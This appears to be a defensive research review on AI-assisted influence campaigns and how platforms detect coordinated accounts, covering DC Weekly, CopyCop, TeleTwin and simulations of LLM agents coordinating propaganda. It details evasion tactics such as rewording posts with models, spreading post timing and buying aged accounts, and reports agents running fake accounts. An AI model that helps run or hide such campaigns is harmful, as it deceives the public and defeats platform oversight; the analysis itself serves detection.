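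The user asked ChatGPT to write like a human journalist and sometimes told it to avoid em-dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI found an article on a Ghanaian news site in which somebody had deleted the dashes, leaving a garbled sentence. Facebook still showed Kenya Watchtower's old name, Farmtown5, and listed administrators in Russia and Ukraine for some of the operation's Pages. Deleting a dash takes seconds, but the operator could not edit Facebook's record of a Page's former names and would have needed another Page to escape it.

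Operators can buy accounts with better histories. *Chameleon Channels* (Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin, 2025) studied Fameswap, an online marketplace for social media accounts. Sales with disclosed prices averaged $731, about 7,000 times the average cost of verifying a new account on X. Asking prices were much higher, and the researchers suspect that the disclosed sales mostly involved smaller accounts. Buyers are partly paying for an audience. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found that accounts for sale across five platforms had a median of more than 7,000 followers.

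Cuevas and colleagues followed 4,641 YouTube channels listed on Fameswap between October 2024 and March 2025, and 1,024 of them took on a new identity. Their subscribers mostly stayed, and on average the channels kept growing. YouTube can easily track these changes because each channel has a permanent ID that survives a change of name. Even so, about 85% of the listed channels were still up after 200 days, and the repurposed ones were no less likely to stay up than the rest.

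OpenAI's "Fish Food" case, which covers the Rybar operation, suggests why an audience is worth paying for. Posts generated from a single prompt drew between 57 and over 150,000 views on different X accounts, and OpenAI attributed the gap mainly to the accounts' follower counts. The posts' wording also differed, so this was not a controlled experiment, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

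Removing an old account is painful for its operator because the operator loses the audience, which is more an asset than an indicator. A model can write replacement posts immediately, but it cannot give a new account hundreds of thousands of followers. Rybar's plans also included costs that AI does little to reduce. The same ChatGPT user worked on proposals for covert campaigns in Africa that included paid articles in French-language media, local agents and large events. The most ambitious proposal had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000.

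Operators who lack an audience can also reach one through established outlets. One of No Bell's Facebook Pages had about 3,000 followers and three others had almost none, but the operation placed articles on established African news sites. Because of those placements, OpenAI put it at the low end of Category Four on the Breakout Scale. Removing the Pages would not have stopped the operation from reaching the news sites' readers.

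### Tools, models and working methods

Bianco ranked tools near the top because an attacker who loses one has to find or build another and learn to use it. This is true of custom posting software but less so of AI models. Operators such as the No Bell user already work with more than one model, and most instructions written for one will work on another. An operator banned by one provider may therefore lose little more than an account, although running a private model takes hardware and some skill. Commercial AI models are often closer to domain names than to hacking tools in how hard they are to replace.

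Working methods also vary in how hard they are to change. In the campaign supporting the alleged cult leader Konstantin Rudnev, instructions to a user in Pakistan required each fake account to post 20 times a day. The organisers could have changed that number with one message. Getting articles into real newspapers requires contacts or a persona that editors believe in, so a campaign that depends on this would have more trouble replacing that method.

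*Beyond Content* (2026) argues that the timing and structure of users' behaviour are more stable signals than what they write. This is plausible for existing campaigns, whose operators have put more effort into disguising their words than their behaviour. The claim may become less true if platforms start relying on timing, since software can vary a posting schedule as easily as a model can vary a sentence.

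### Olivieri and Guadagno's pyramid

Olivieri and Guadagno, in *Integrating EWACS and the Reimagined Pyramid of Pain*, had already adapted Bianco's model as part of a proposed early warning system for information operations. Olivieri, Guadagno and colleagues, in *EWACS as a Backbone for Wargaming and Decision Support*, list its six levels:

| Level | Olivieri and Guadagno's version | Closest match in the version above |
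|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individual messages | Exact copies of texts and images |
| 2 | Accounts | Account artefacts |
| 3 | Content themes and narratives | None |
| 4 | Network structures | None |
| 5 | Tactics, techniques and procedures | Working methods |
| 6 | Strategic objectives | None |

Their pyramid has no separate level for phone numbers, domains or tools. This suits a government analyst who sees only public posts, but a platform that used it would lose some of its best private evidence. The pyramid also includes narratives and objectives, which a platform has no good way to deny. An operator can easily drop a narrative, as the Takaichi campaign apparently did with Inner Mongolia, and honest people may believe the same narrative. Strategic objectives are durable, since an operator working for a government cannot choose new ones. But investigators usually have to guess at them, and removing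 accounts does not change what a government wants.

Network structures, meaning the connections between accounts, are a useful addition to the pyramid. An operator can easily replace one account, but rebuilding the connections among hundreds takes longer.

Olivieri and colleagues designed their version to compare possible responses in a simulation, not to sort a platform's evidence. They expect defenders to act mainly on narratives, network structures and methods. They also warn that acting at higher levels is more demanding and risky for the defender, which Bianco's pyramid leaves out. They say that their paper does not demonstrate effectiveness, and the version proposed here is also untested.

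### What AI changed at DC Weekly

The best measurements of AI's effect on a working campaign come from DC Weekly, a Russian operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. The site published a constant stream of ordinary news under the names of invented journalists. It mixed in more than a dozen fabricated stories, mostly about Ukrainian corruption. One claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts, and members of the US Congress repeated the claim.

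For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023. Until 20 September, its operators copied stories word for word, largely from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and often just replaced the source's name with their own. After that date, the wording was new. One of the first new articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that it did not necessarily reflect the views of Fox News.

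The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues based the earlier level on the busier part of the period before the change, because output had dropped in the final two months. DC Weekly averaged about 650 articles a week over the eight months. For comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that 400 people at Russia's Internet Research Agency produced almost 1,000 pieces of content a week at their peak in 2016. These two figures can't be used to calculate a saving per article, because rewriting the news is easier than running hundreds of personas, and Wack and colleagues did not know what DC Weekly cost to run.

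The content changed too. Wack and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of this mix, which is low if an article sticks to one topic and high if it covers several evenly. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more subjects. However, the site's sources also broadened to include Fox News and more Russian state media, and it gave more attention to guns and crime, even after the researchers accounted for the wars in Ukraine and Israel.

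Copying articles already cost almost nothing, so cheaper writing is probably only part of the benefit. The model could also add the operators' preferred slant to stories from mainstream outlets. Some articles still contained the model's notes about its instructions, including an instruction to favour Republicans and Trump. Other leaked notes show that the operators used a model to score possible source articles for importance.

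To test whether quality suffered, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. The study covers one website, and the researchers could not rule out that the operation had changed in other ways at the same time.

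After DC Weekly began using AI, its articles no longer matched their sources word for word, but Wack and colleagues could still trace many of them. The facts, people and quotations were the same, and DC Weekly published its version on the same day with the same photographs or videos. The operators had changed the text, the easiest indicator to replace, but kept their routine. They also reused the images, which belong at the same low level of the pyramid as the text.

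The BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023. Within months, similar sites appeared, claiming to be newspapers in other American cities. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) calls the wider network CopyCop and counts at least 200 new sites between March and September 2025. Some mirrored others so that the network could lose a site and keep its content online. CopyCop had also switched to open-source language models. An AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) identifies these as uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 that the network runs itself.

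CopyCop has replaced its domains and models, but its basic method is still recognisable after two years. Recorded Future calls the improvements in CopyCop's methods marginal. This fits Bianco's ranking, but the operators have felt little of the pain he predicted, which comes when defenders both detect a method and block it. Investigators have recognised CopyCop's method many times, but nobody can stop people from opening websites and rewriting the news.

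### Durable indicators are often imprecise

Bianco's rule against APTX worked partly because encrypted RAR transfers were uncommon on his company's network. If employees had sent such files every day, the rule would have produced constant false alarms. On a social media platform, most of the habits that campaigns rely on are common among honest users, who also post on a schedule, repeat slogans, buy old accounts and rename pages.

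Cuevas and colleagues estimate that about 0.25% of YouTube channels took on a new identity in the first three months of 2025, or roughly 170,000 channels if that rate holds across the 68 million in the index they sampled from. About 17% of the repurposed channels they analysed from this wider sample had political content, compared with 19% of ordinary channels. A new identity leaves a durable trace because the channel keeps its permanent ID, but that trace alone would not help YouTube find political campaigns. Even among the channels from Fameswap, nearly half showed no content of the kinds that YouTube's policies treat as sensitive. For example, one sports page became a musician's page.

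Analysts can also easily mistake ordinary political talk for an AI campaign. Cho and Yoon (2026), in *Amplification to Synthesis*, compared tweets from the evenings of presidential debates in 2016 and 2024. They grouped tweets on the same subject and measured how much the words in each group overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average fell from 0.99 to 0.27, which they consider consistent with the use of generative AI. But the 2016 tweets all came from known Russian troll accounts, and many were retweets, which copy the original exactly. The 2024 tweets came from a general collection about the election, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of AI from the difference between trolls and the public.

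The 2024 data still show what a detector would face. One group of tweets was about Taylor Swift's endorsement of Kamala Harris, which many people described in their own words. In the most synchronised group, 385 of 616 tweets appeared in the same second as at least one other, and one second had 26. A platform might expect an AI campaign to involve many accounts writing about one subject at the same moment in different words, but the same thing happens when something surprising occurs on live television. *IO Factory* (2026) concludes that content and the behaviour of single accounts are no longer enough to separate organic from engineered activity, and that investigators have to look at a whole campaign over time.

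Indicators at the base of the influence pyramid are also less precise than those at the base of Bianco's. The hash of a malicious file identifies that file almost with certainty, but thousands of honest people may post identical text because a union or fan club asked them to. Some of the most useful indicators are in the middle of the pyramid. Kenya Watchtower, a supposed Kenyan news outlet, had a suspicious history because its Page had started out as Farmtown5. An honest publisher might buy an old Page, but few would also have administrators in Russia and publish an author whose claimed doctorate nobody can find a record of.

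### Recovering some precision

Platforms can combine indicators that are weak on their own, as in the earlier example of the email provider and the generated face. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) reports that current methods combine similar content, timing, duplicated posts and connections between accounts.

Combining indicators can make a rule less durable, however, because the operator can escape it by changing whichever indicator is easiest to change. If a rule requires both an unusual email provider and a generated face, the operator only has to change the face. A platform can reduce this problem by scoring accounts on many signals, so that no single one is essential. Bianco's team had a similar safeguard, since they could fall back on addresses and domains whenever APTX changed the pattern in its traffic. A flexible score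 will usually flag more innocent accounts than a strict rule, so the platform has to choose between flagging more innocent accounts and missing more of the campaign's accounts.

AI developers can also recover some precision by searching for the exact text their models produced. OpenAI could do this for each Fish Food post because it had the original batch, even though rewording had prevented X from using exact matches. This works only while the operator uses a provider that looks for such matches. CopyCop uses private models, so outside providers cannot see its prompts. Small edits, such as No Bell's deletion of dashes, can also defeat an exact search, though not a search for similar text.

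A match is also stronger evidence of where the text came from than of who runs the account. OpenAI could not determine how the Fish Food posts reached the X accounts, some of which also seem to have posted material from other sources. The account owners may have worked for Rybar, bought its content or had some looser arrangement. On Telegram, four accounts posted texts from another batch, and two of those posts quoted the other two. An outsider without access to the prompts could at least have seen that these accounts were promoting one another.

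## Detecting coordination between accounts

Antivirus software can recognise a known malicious file by its hash. Influence campaigns have no such signature, so researchers look for groups of accounts that resemble one another more than accounts run by independent people would. For example, a single account changing its name is unremarkable, but a group of accounts that keep exchanging the same names is hard to explain as chance.

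In *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2020), Pacheco, Hui and colleagues turned this idea into a general method. They assume that authentic users are "somewhat independent of each other" and treat a surprising lack of independence as evidence of coordination.

### From shared traces to clusters

An investigator first chooses a trace, which is something that accounts would probably have in common if they were working together, such as links, reposts, wording, images, hashtags or posting times. The investigator drops accounts with too little activity to judge, then counts how often each remaining account shared each item. These counts form the account's vector, with one number for every item in the data.

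The next step is to compare each pair of accounts. The simplest measure is Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items that both accounts shared by the number that at least one of them shared:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose one account shared links a, b, c and d, and another shared b, c, d and e. They have three links in common out of five, so their Jaccard similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

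This treats every link alike, although two accounts that share an obscure link are more suspicious than two that share the day's main headline. Investigators therefore often give rare items more weight. In a common scheme called TF-IDF, they multiply the number of times an account shared an item by log(N/n), where N is the number of accounts in the data and n is the number that shared the item. They then compare the weighted vectors x and y using cosine similarity:

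cos(x, y) = Σxᵢyᵢ / (√Σxᵢ² × √Σyᵢ²)

The result is 0 if the accounts have nothing in common and 1 if they shared the same items in the same proportions. Without weights, the two accounts in the example score 3/4. If 500 of 1,000 accounts shared each popular link and ten shared each rare one, a popular link has a weight of 0.3 and a rare one has a weight of 2, using logarithms to base 10. With these weights, the similarity falls to 0.06 if b, c and d are popular and a and e are rare, and rises to 0.99 if the reverse is true, while the Jaccard similarity is 0.6 in both cases.

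Finally, the investigator draws a network linking similar accounts, removes the weak links, and examines the remaining clusters. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of these methods, describes a variant that links similar posts instead and then identifies the accounts that posted them. Pacheco and colleagues recommend that a person inspect every suspicious cluster, because the method can't distinguish malicious coordination from harmless coordination.

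### Thresholds and time windows

The investigator has to decide how strong a tie must be to count. In the example, a threshold of 0.7 would keep the tie under unweighted cosine similarity and remove it under Jaccard. Pacheco and colleagues often kept a fixed share of the strongest ties instead, such as the top 1%. This adapts the threshold to the data, but it keeps some ties even if every account is honest.

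Choosing a time window involves a similar trade-off. Suppose two unconnected people each post eight times a day at random moments. If an investigator divides the day into half-hour slots, an average of 1.3 pairs of their posts a day will fall in the same slot by chance. Two-minute slots reduce this to 0.09 pairs but would miss an operator who spreads posts over an hour. Honest people can also forward posts very quickly. In the *TeleTwin* dataset of about 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels covering the conflicts in Gaza and Iran, about one in ten forwards came within roughly two minutes of the original post.

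For years, researchers had to choose thresholds without knowing which accounts belonged to campaigns. In *Unmasking the Web of Deceit*, Luceri, Pantè and colleagues (2023) tested thresholds on tweets that Twitter had published from accounts it suspended for taking part in state-backed operations. They measured performance with AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random campaign account above a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

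| Trace | Earlier threshold | AUC | Tuned threshold | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickly reposting the same users | Within 10 seconds | 0.53 | Within 60 seconds, top 50% of ties | 0.62 |
| Reposting the same tweets | Top 0.5% of ties | 0.55 | Top 20% | 0.69 |
| Sharing the same links | Top 0.5% of ties | 0.61 | Top 20% | 0.72 |
| Using the same sequence of hashtags | At least 5 hashtags | 0.59 | At least 3, top 35% of ties | 0.68 |
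| Similar text | Similarity of 0.7 | 0.47 | Similarity of 0.95 | 0.52 |

Most of the earlier thresholds were stricter than the tuned ones, probably because researchers wanted to avoid accusing innocent people. The threshold for text similarity was the exception, and text similarity was hardly better than guessing even after tuning. These accounts were active between 2010 and 2020, so text was already a poor signal before operators had chatbots.

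### Five cases on Twitter

Pacheco and colleagues tried their method on five different traces.

| Trace | Setting | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account names | Records from a bot-checking service | Two or more accounts used the same name | 7,879 accounts |
| Images | Hong Kong protests | Top 1% of ties | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the protests and two against |
| Hashtags | US midterm elections of 2018 | Same sequence of at least five hashtags in a day | 1,809 accounts |
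| Reposts | The White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer group | Top 0.5% of ties | Clusters for and against the group |
| Timing | Cryptocurrencies | Posts in the same half-hour slots, top 0.5% of ties | Apparent price manipulation, mixed with other spam |

Linking accounts by shared names needed no threshold, because accounts seldom have an innocent reason to exchange names. One cluster of six accounts shared seven names, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt, and seems to have tried to raise money from both Trump's supporters and his opponents. Linking accounts by when they posted was less precise. It found accounts that were posting together, but many of their tweets had nothing to do with cryptocurrencies.

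Pacheco and colleagues also ran a bot detector on the accounts from three of the five cases. In two, most of the coordinated accounts looked human, so a search for bots would have missed them. The five cases demonstrate the method but do not measure how much it finds. The researchers checked some of the flagged accounts by hand, but they had no list of campaign accounts with which to count the ones they had missed.

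### Combining traces

A trace that exposes one campaign may miss many of the accounts in another. Luceri and colleagues studied campaigns from six countries or groups of countries. Shared links connected 94% of the Russian campaign accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while reposts of the same tweets connected 59% of the Russian accounts and 94% of the Cuban ones. They therefore built a combined network that linked two accounts if any of five traces connected them. It included between 84% and 97% of the campaign accounts from each country or group.

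Many honest accounts also have ties in such a network. To separate them from campaign accounts, Luceri and colleagues measured each account's centrality, which depends on how many others it resembles and how well connected those others are. An honest user might closely match one friend, whereas a campaign account tends to match many others, even if only weakly. Ranking accounts by centrality instead of keeping the strongest ties raised precision, the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, by an average of 0.42. Recall, the share of campaign accounts that the method finds, stayed about the same.

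Luceri and colleagues then trained a classifier on the positions of labelled accounts in the network. With all the countries combined, it had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.70.

### Following a campaign across platforms

An operator can share the same link, image or recording on several platforms, whereas a repost stays on one. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations* (2024) applies Luceri and colleagues' approach to X posts about the US presidential election from May to July 2024. The researchers found a network of accounts that shared links to outside websites, some of which were imitations or duplicates, and promoted right-leaning narratives with repeated messages and AI-generated images. They followed the links from the accounts on X to the rest of the operation.

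In *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods*, Giglietto, Marino and colleagues (2025) describe CooRTweet, a tool that can detect coordinated sharing of links, images, text or audio. They used it with a program that recognises near-identical media to connect accounts on YouTube and TikTok that had posted the same material. On TikTok they also matched soundtracks, which can link videos with different titles. CooRTweet detected 92% of coordination in early tests on labelled data, but this rate doesn't show how many honest accounts it would flag.

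An alert system built on this work began as a small pilot and has since identified more than 10,000 coordinated links and discovered over 2,100 accounts. Its clusters include gambling and other commercial networks as well as political ones.

### Testing on campaigns that platforms had already caught

Most of these accuracy figures come from campaigns that a platform had already found. Luceri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside Twitter knows exactly how it identified the accounts. If Twitter found them partly through shared links and reposts, a detector that uses the same traces should do well on them but might do much worse on campaigns that Twitter missed.

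The honest accounts in a test can be mislabelled too. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (2024) mixes tweets from known campaigns with other tweets on the same subjects. In one test, the campaign tweets came from the Internet Research Agency, and the supposedly honest tweets were ones from June 2016 about Black Lives Matter that were still online in July 2023. If Twitter had missed a campaign account, it would be labelled honest, and a detector would get a worse score for finding it.

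Campaign accounts also tend to have longer records than the accounts they are compared with. Twitter released the campaign accounts' full histories, while Luceri and colleagues' control data had up to 100 tweets per user for each operation. Their totals give averages of about 5,100 tweets per campaign account and 81 per control account. An account with thousands of tweets has many more chances to match another, so some of the difference the detectors found may be due to the amount of data.

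Detectors also do worse outside the conditions they were trained on. *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis* (2020) reports that its classifier could reliably separate campaign-like activity from ordinary coordination on Twitter, but performed worse on new campaigns or legitimate communities, both of which a platform would regularly encounter.

*Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) identified 734,173 coordinated accounts in Chinese-language activity on Japanese-language X, then checked how many X had suspended. X had already suspended 96.8% of them, including every account that posted mainly political claims. This could mean that X is good at catching political campaigns, but it could also mean that the paper's method finds the same crude accounts that X does and that both miss more sophisticated ones.

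### Few campaign accounts among many honest ones

Even a very accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags, because campaign accounts are rare. Suppose a platform has 100 million accounts, 10,000 of them belong to campaigns, and the detector finds 90% of the campaign accounts. These figures and the error rates in the table are invented.

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Campaign accounts found | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flagged accounts in campaigns |
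|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 99,990 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 9,000 | 9,999 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 90% |

Even at an error rate of one in a thousand, the platform would ban about 11 honest users for each campaign account if it removed everyone the detector flagged.

The same problem affects published results. Campaign accounts made up about 6% of Luceri and colleagues' data, far more than on a real platform. Their classifier's precision of 0.95 and recall of 0.70 therefore mean that it wrongly flagged roughly 0.2% of honest accounts. On the imaginary platform, it would find 7,000 campaign accounts and flag more than 200,000 honest ones, so only about 3% of the flagged accounts would be campaign accounts. This is a rough estimate from average scores, but it shows that high precision in a test means little unless the share of campaign accounts in the data is also known.

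Platforms can raise the share of correct matches by searching where campaign accounts are more common. Suppose a suspicious hashtag leads investigators to 200,000 accounts, of which 2,000 belong to a campaign. With the same recall and an error rate of 0.1%, they would find 1,800 campaign accounts and flag 198 honest ones, so about 90% of the matches would be correct. The error rate might not stay that low, though, because a political hashtag also attracts activists who post in similar ways. Investigators can save some work by reviewing whole clusters, because one innocent explanation may clear hundreds of accounts at once.

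Many correct matches will have nothing to do with politics. In the study of Japanese-language X, most of the coordinated activity was commercial, and political claims made up 0.038% of the posts. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reports that X found about 200,000 Chinese bot accounts in August 2026, about 200 of which were posting against AI data centres. A platform may want to remove all of them for spamming, but investigators looking for influence campaigns would have to sort through many advertisements.

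### When AI varies the wording

TeleTwin gets around the problem of unreliable labels by planting invented campaigns in real Telegram data, so the channels in each campaign are known exactly. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Each channel imitated the voice of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day, plus either one or four that promoted a fictional claim. A language model wrote the text.

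The researchers then tested five signals, first against campaigns that each one should catch and then against campaigns that avoided it.

| Signal | AUC at its best | Change in the campaign | AUC after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the message | 0.36–0.53 |
| Same link within an hour | 1.00 | No shared link | No better than chance |
| Posts in the same two minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
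| Overlapping words, in reworded posts | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without distinctive names | 0.74–0.80 |
| Similar meaning | 1.00 | Vague claims, and one campaign post a day instead of four | 0.87–0.94 |

The first three changes are easy to make, but similar meaning is harder to avoid because the campaign has a message to spread. The researchers measured similarity in meaning with a model that turns each post into a vector, with posts of similar meaning close together. The model works across languages, so the detector caught campaigns that were half in Russian and half in English as easily as the others.

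Detection failed on the quiet campaigns despite good scores. Each campaign had ten channels among up to 195 real ones. On average, one or fewer of the ten channels ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. The rest were real channels that resembled one another even more than the campaign's channels did. Staying quiet does limit a campaign's reach, since it repeats its message only a quarter as often.

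Other researchers use signals besides the similarity between posts. Grimme (2026), in *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, runs an AI-text detector on many messages and pools the results by user, period and topic. A detector that is unreliable on one short post can still be useful over hundreds, as long as its mistakes aren't all in the same direction. The method found campaigns that Grimme had generated with GPT and planted in real data. It also found growing amounts of AI-written content in discussion of the 2024 US election, but honest users who write with AI would add to this increase too.

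*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (2026) compares how much accounts change over time. In data on an AI-powered botnet, the bots changed what they posted more than human users did. The signal was weaker for some state campaigns from Venezuela and Uganda, and the researchers note that some campaigns employ real people.

Reposts between the accounts may remain visible no matter how an operator words the posts, because the accounts have to promote one another to make a message look popular. Rewording doesn't affect a platform's private records either.

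### Accounts run by AI agents

In the campaigns described so far, people mostly decided what to post and used AI to write it. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that groups of AI agents could soon do both. According to the Max Planck Society's *AI “swarms” could quietly threaten democracy*, the main danger is a false impression that most people agree, which can change what others think is normal.

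The article is a policy paper, not an experiment. idw's *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), a press release about it, lists the proposed defences, including ways for users to verify themselves without giving up their privacy, a shared observatory for evidence, and detection of "statistically unlikely coordination". Detecting such coordination requires an estimate of how often honest people coordinate. Pacheco and colleagues suggested estimating this by shuffling the links between accounts and items many times and counting how often strong ties appear by chance, but they left this to future work. Shuffling would also not account for honest people who organise.

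*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a small social network to see whether AI agents would coordinate without human direction. Ten of the 50 agents were operators who had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts, and half of these users shared the campaign's politics. In the first of three conditions, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they held regular discussions and received an agreed strategy.

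| Measure | Goal only | Known teammates | Group strategy | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' reposts that promoted one another | 82% | 96% | 94% | – |
| Similarity of text | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Similarity of reposts | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Telling the agents who their teammates were had nearly as much effect as letting them plan together. One agent said it wanted to repost a message because it "strongly supports my teammate's message". The agents that held discussions recommended promoting successful posts, supporting one another and using shared phrases. Human operators also use these tactics, and coordination detectors look for them. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) reports consistent results in a later version with 500 agents.

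The simulation doesn't show that real AI campaigns would be easy to catch. The operators' texts were almost as similar when they didn't know their teammates, so much of the similarity probably came from having the same goal and instructions. The researchers also compared the operators with ordinary agents of mixed politics, but a fairer test would use honest supporters of the same candidate, who also share a goal. The instructions that the researchers describe also don't include avoiding detection.

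Simulations can also make honest accounts look coordinated. TeleTwin moved its campaigns from real Telegram data into a simulated Telegram where AI agents ran all the channels, and every detector failed. The agents running honest channels reacted to the same news in much the same way, and their typical coordination score was about 40 times higher than that of the real channels. Detectors could face a milder version of this problem on real platforms if many honest users come to rely on the same few models.

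Some evidence now comes from outside the laboratory. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) draws on interviews with American officials and security researchers, and reports that Iranian, Chinese and Israeli groups used freely available Chinese models to create hundreds of agents. The agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and coordinated their posts with little human involvement. Agents in the Iranian campaign posed as Americans living in major cities, and their accounts had nearly 80,000 followers. The officials and researchers called the campaigns crude.

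IntelEye, one of two Israeli companies involved, disputes part of this account. According to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, the company says it was doing defensive research. Its co-founder said it had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to AI agents, but only about 1,000 worked and the agents had little success. He has an obvious reason to play the project down, but his version and the officials' agree that AI agents ran large numbers of accounts during 2026. Neither version includes the signals that gave the accounts away, so it is unclear how well coordination detectors would have worked against them.

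### Fans, activists and newsrooms

The largest cluster that Pacheco and colleagues found in hashtag data from one day in October 2018 contained 404 accounts. Their tweets came from an app called Backfire Trump, which tweeted at Donald Trump on users' behalf whenever somebody died in a shooting. The accounts used identical sequences of hashtags, but their users may well have been real people who wanted stricter gun laws. The researchers also flagged two accounts that promoted a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare group.

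Fan clubs and unions also coordinate their posts, and share buttons on news websites produce identical messages from people who don't know one another. A detector relying on matching text or timing would flag all of them. A strict threshold wouldn't help, because organised supporters can resemble one another as closely as fake accounts do.

Newsrooms publish similar reports because they cover the same events and use the same news agencies. In TeleTwin's first tests, large news channels looked more suspicious than the planted campaigns only because they posted so much. The researchers corrected for this by dividing the number of matching posts by √(n₁ × n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the two channels' post counts. Two newsrooms with 100 posts each and 20 matches would then score 0.20, while two campaign channels with 14 posts each and four matches would score 0.29.

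This correction works less well when a campaign is quiet. To catch 80% of the channels in one quiet campaign, the detector had to flag 16.6% of the real channels, including 30% of those offering alternative views of geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compared words had the opposite bias. During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. The groups are small, so the exact rates may not mean much, but a platform that acted on these matches automatically could unintentionally silence one side of a conflict.

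A detector can also mistake a campaign's real audience for part of the campaign. In the simulated Telegram, some honest channels that followed campaign channels began to repeat the campaign's claims in their own words. In each of two runs, the detector flagged roughly 65 honest channels, and 11 of them had done this. They looked like members of the campaign because it had persuaded them, although they were AI agents, which may be easier to persuade than people.

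Because coordination can be innocent, Giglietto and colleagues also assess whether the accounts are authentic, where the material comes from and what impact it has. They rated one case as medium to low in likelihood even though the material had spread widely.

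## Where influence campaigns differ from intrusions

The intrusion kill chain relies on intruders using a company's network in ways its owners didn't intend. Hired trolls use a social media platform as its owners intended, just as fan clubs and newsrooms do. The kill chain works against attackers who have to cross a defended boundary, can't skip a step, reuse their tools to save money, and leave traces that honest users don't. Influence campaigns only partly meet each of these conditions.

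### Crossing a boundary

Nobody outside a company has a right to put files on its network, so the company can treat an unfamiliar file as an intrusion. But a platform invites strangers to open accounts, post and buy advertisements. Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Disinformation* that operators "repurpose the exact same actions" that keep a platform running, such as posting and recommending. An influence campaign therefore has no step equivalent to an attacker's file entering the network. A platform also can't put a firewall between its users and strangers, because many users came to hear from people they don't know.

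Operators still break rules, often before they post anything. Taking over somebody's account is an intrusion in the usual sense, and Nimmo and Hutchins give it its own phase, which includes breaking into an outside app that has access to well-known accounts. Registering under a false identity also breaks many platforms' rules, but it is harder to recognise because the operator enters a name and a working phone number like everyone else. Before the platform can enforce its rule, it has to decide whether the name is false and whether that matters.

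Some influence campaigns could reach voters through AI chatbots without anyone posting the material on social media. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports on a network of fake local news sites across 14 American states. Researchers think its purpose is to make AI chatbots favour certain candidates. *Fake Think Tanks, AI Influence Campaigns, and the Outbreak Nobody Is Watching* (Orr Bueno, 2026) describes the Hanover Institute for Public Policy, a supposedly American think tank invented by a marketing firm working for Israel's government. It published over 100 unsigned reports in little more than a week, apparently to influence search engines and AI assistants. A chatbot's developer has more of a boundary to defend against such campaigns than a social platform does, because the developer can choose which websites the chatbot relies on.

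### Breaking a link thins a campaign

An operator can skip most of the ten phases in Nimmo and Hutchins's chain. Getting material in front of people is the most likely candidate for a step every campaign needs. In 2024, Nimmo told the Californian broadcaster KQED that AI helped operators produce more and translate better, but did not solve their main problem, which was distribution. But operators can distribute material through many channels, such as their own accounts, advertisements, newspapers and radio stations, so blocking one channel doesn't stop distribution.

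Even an operator who uses only social media accounts makes many attempts at once. Suppose 1,000 accounts each have to get past five independent checks, and each check catches half of the accounts that reach it. About 31 accounts would get past all five. A single intrusion attempt facing five such defences would fail 97% of the time, and a failed attempt gains the attacker nothing. The chance that the campaign would lose all 1,000 accounts is less than one in a trillion.

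In one respect, this comparison favors the platform. An intruder who made 1,000 separate attempts would also succeed about 31 times, and one success might be enough to steal everything. But a campaign meant to look like a crowd is much less effective with 31 accounts than with 1,000.

The result depends on the checks being independent, as these invented cases show:

| How the checks work | What remains of 1,000 accounts |
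|---|---|
| Each independently catches half | About 31 |
| Each catches 90% of 500 careless accounts and 10% of 500 careful ones | About 295 |
| All five look for the same flaw, which half the accounts have | 500 |
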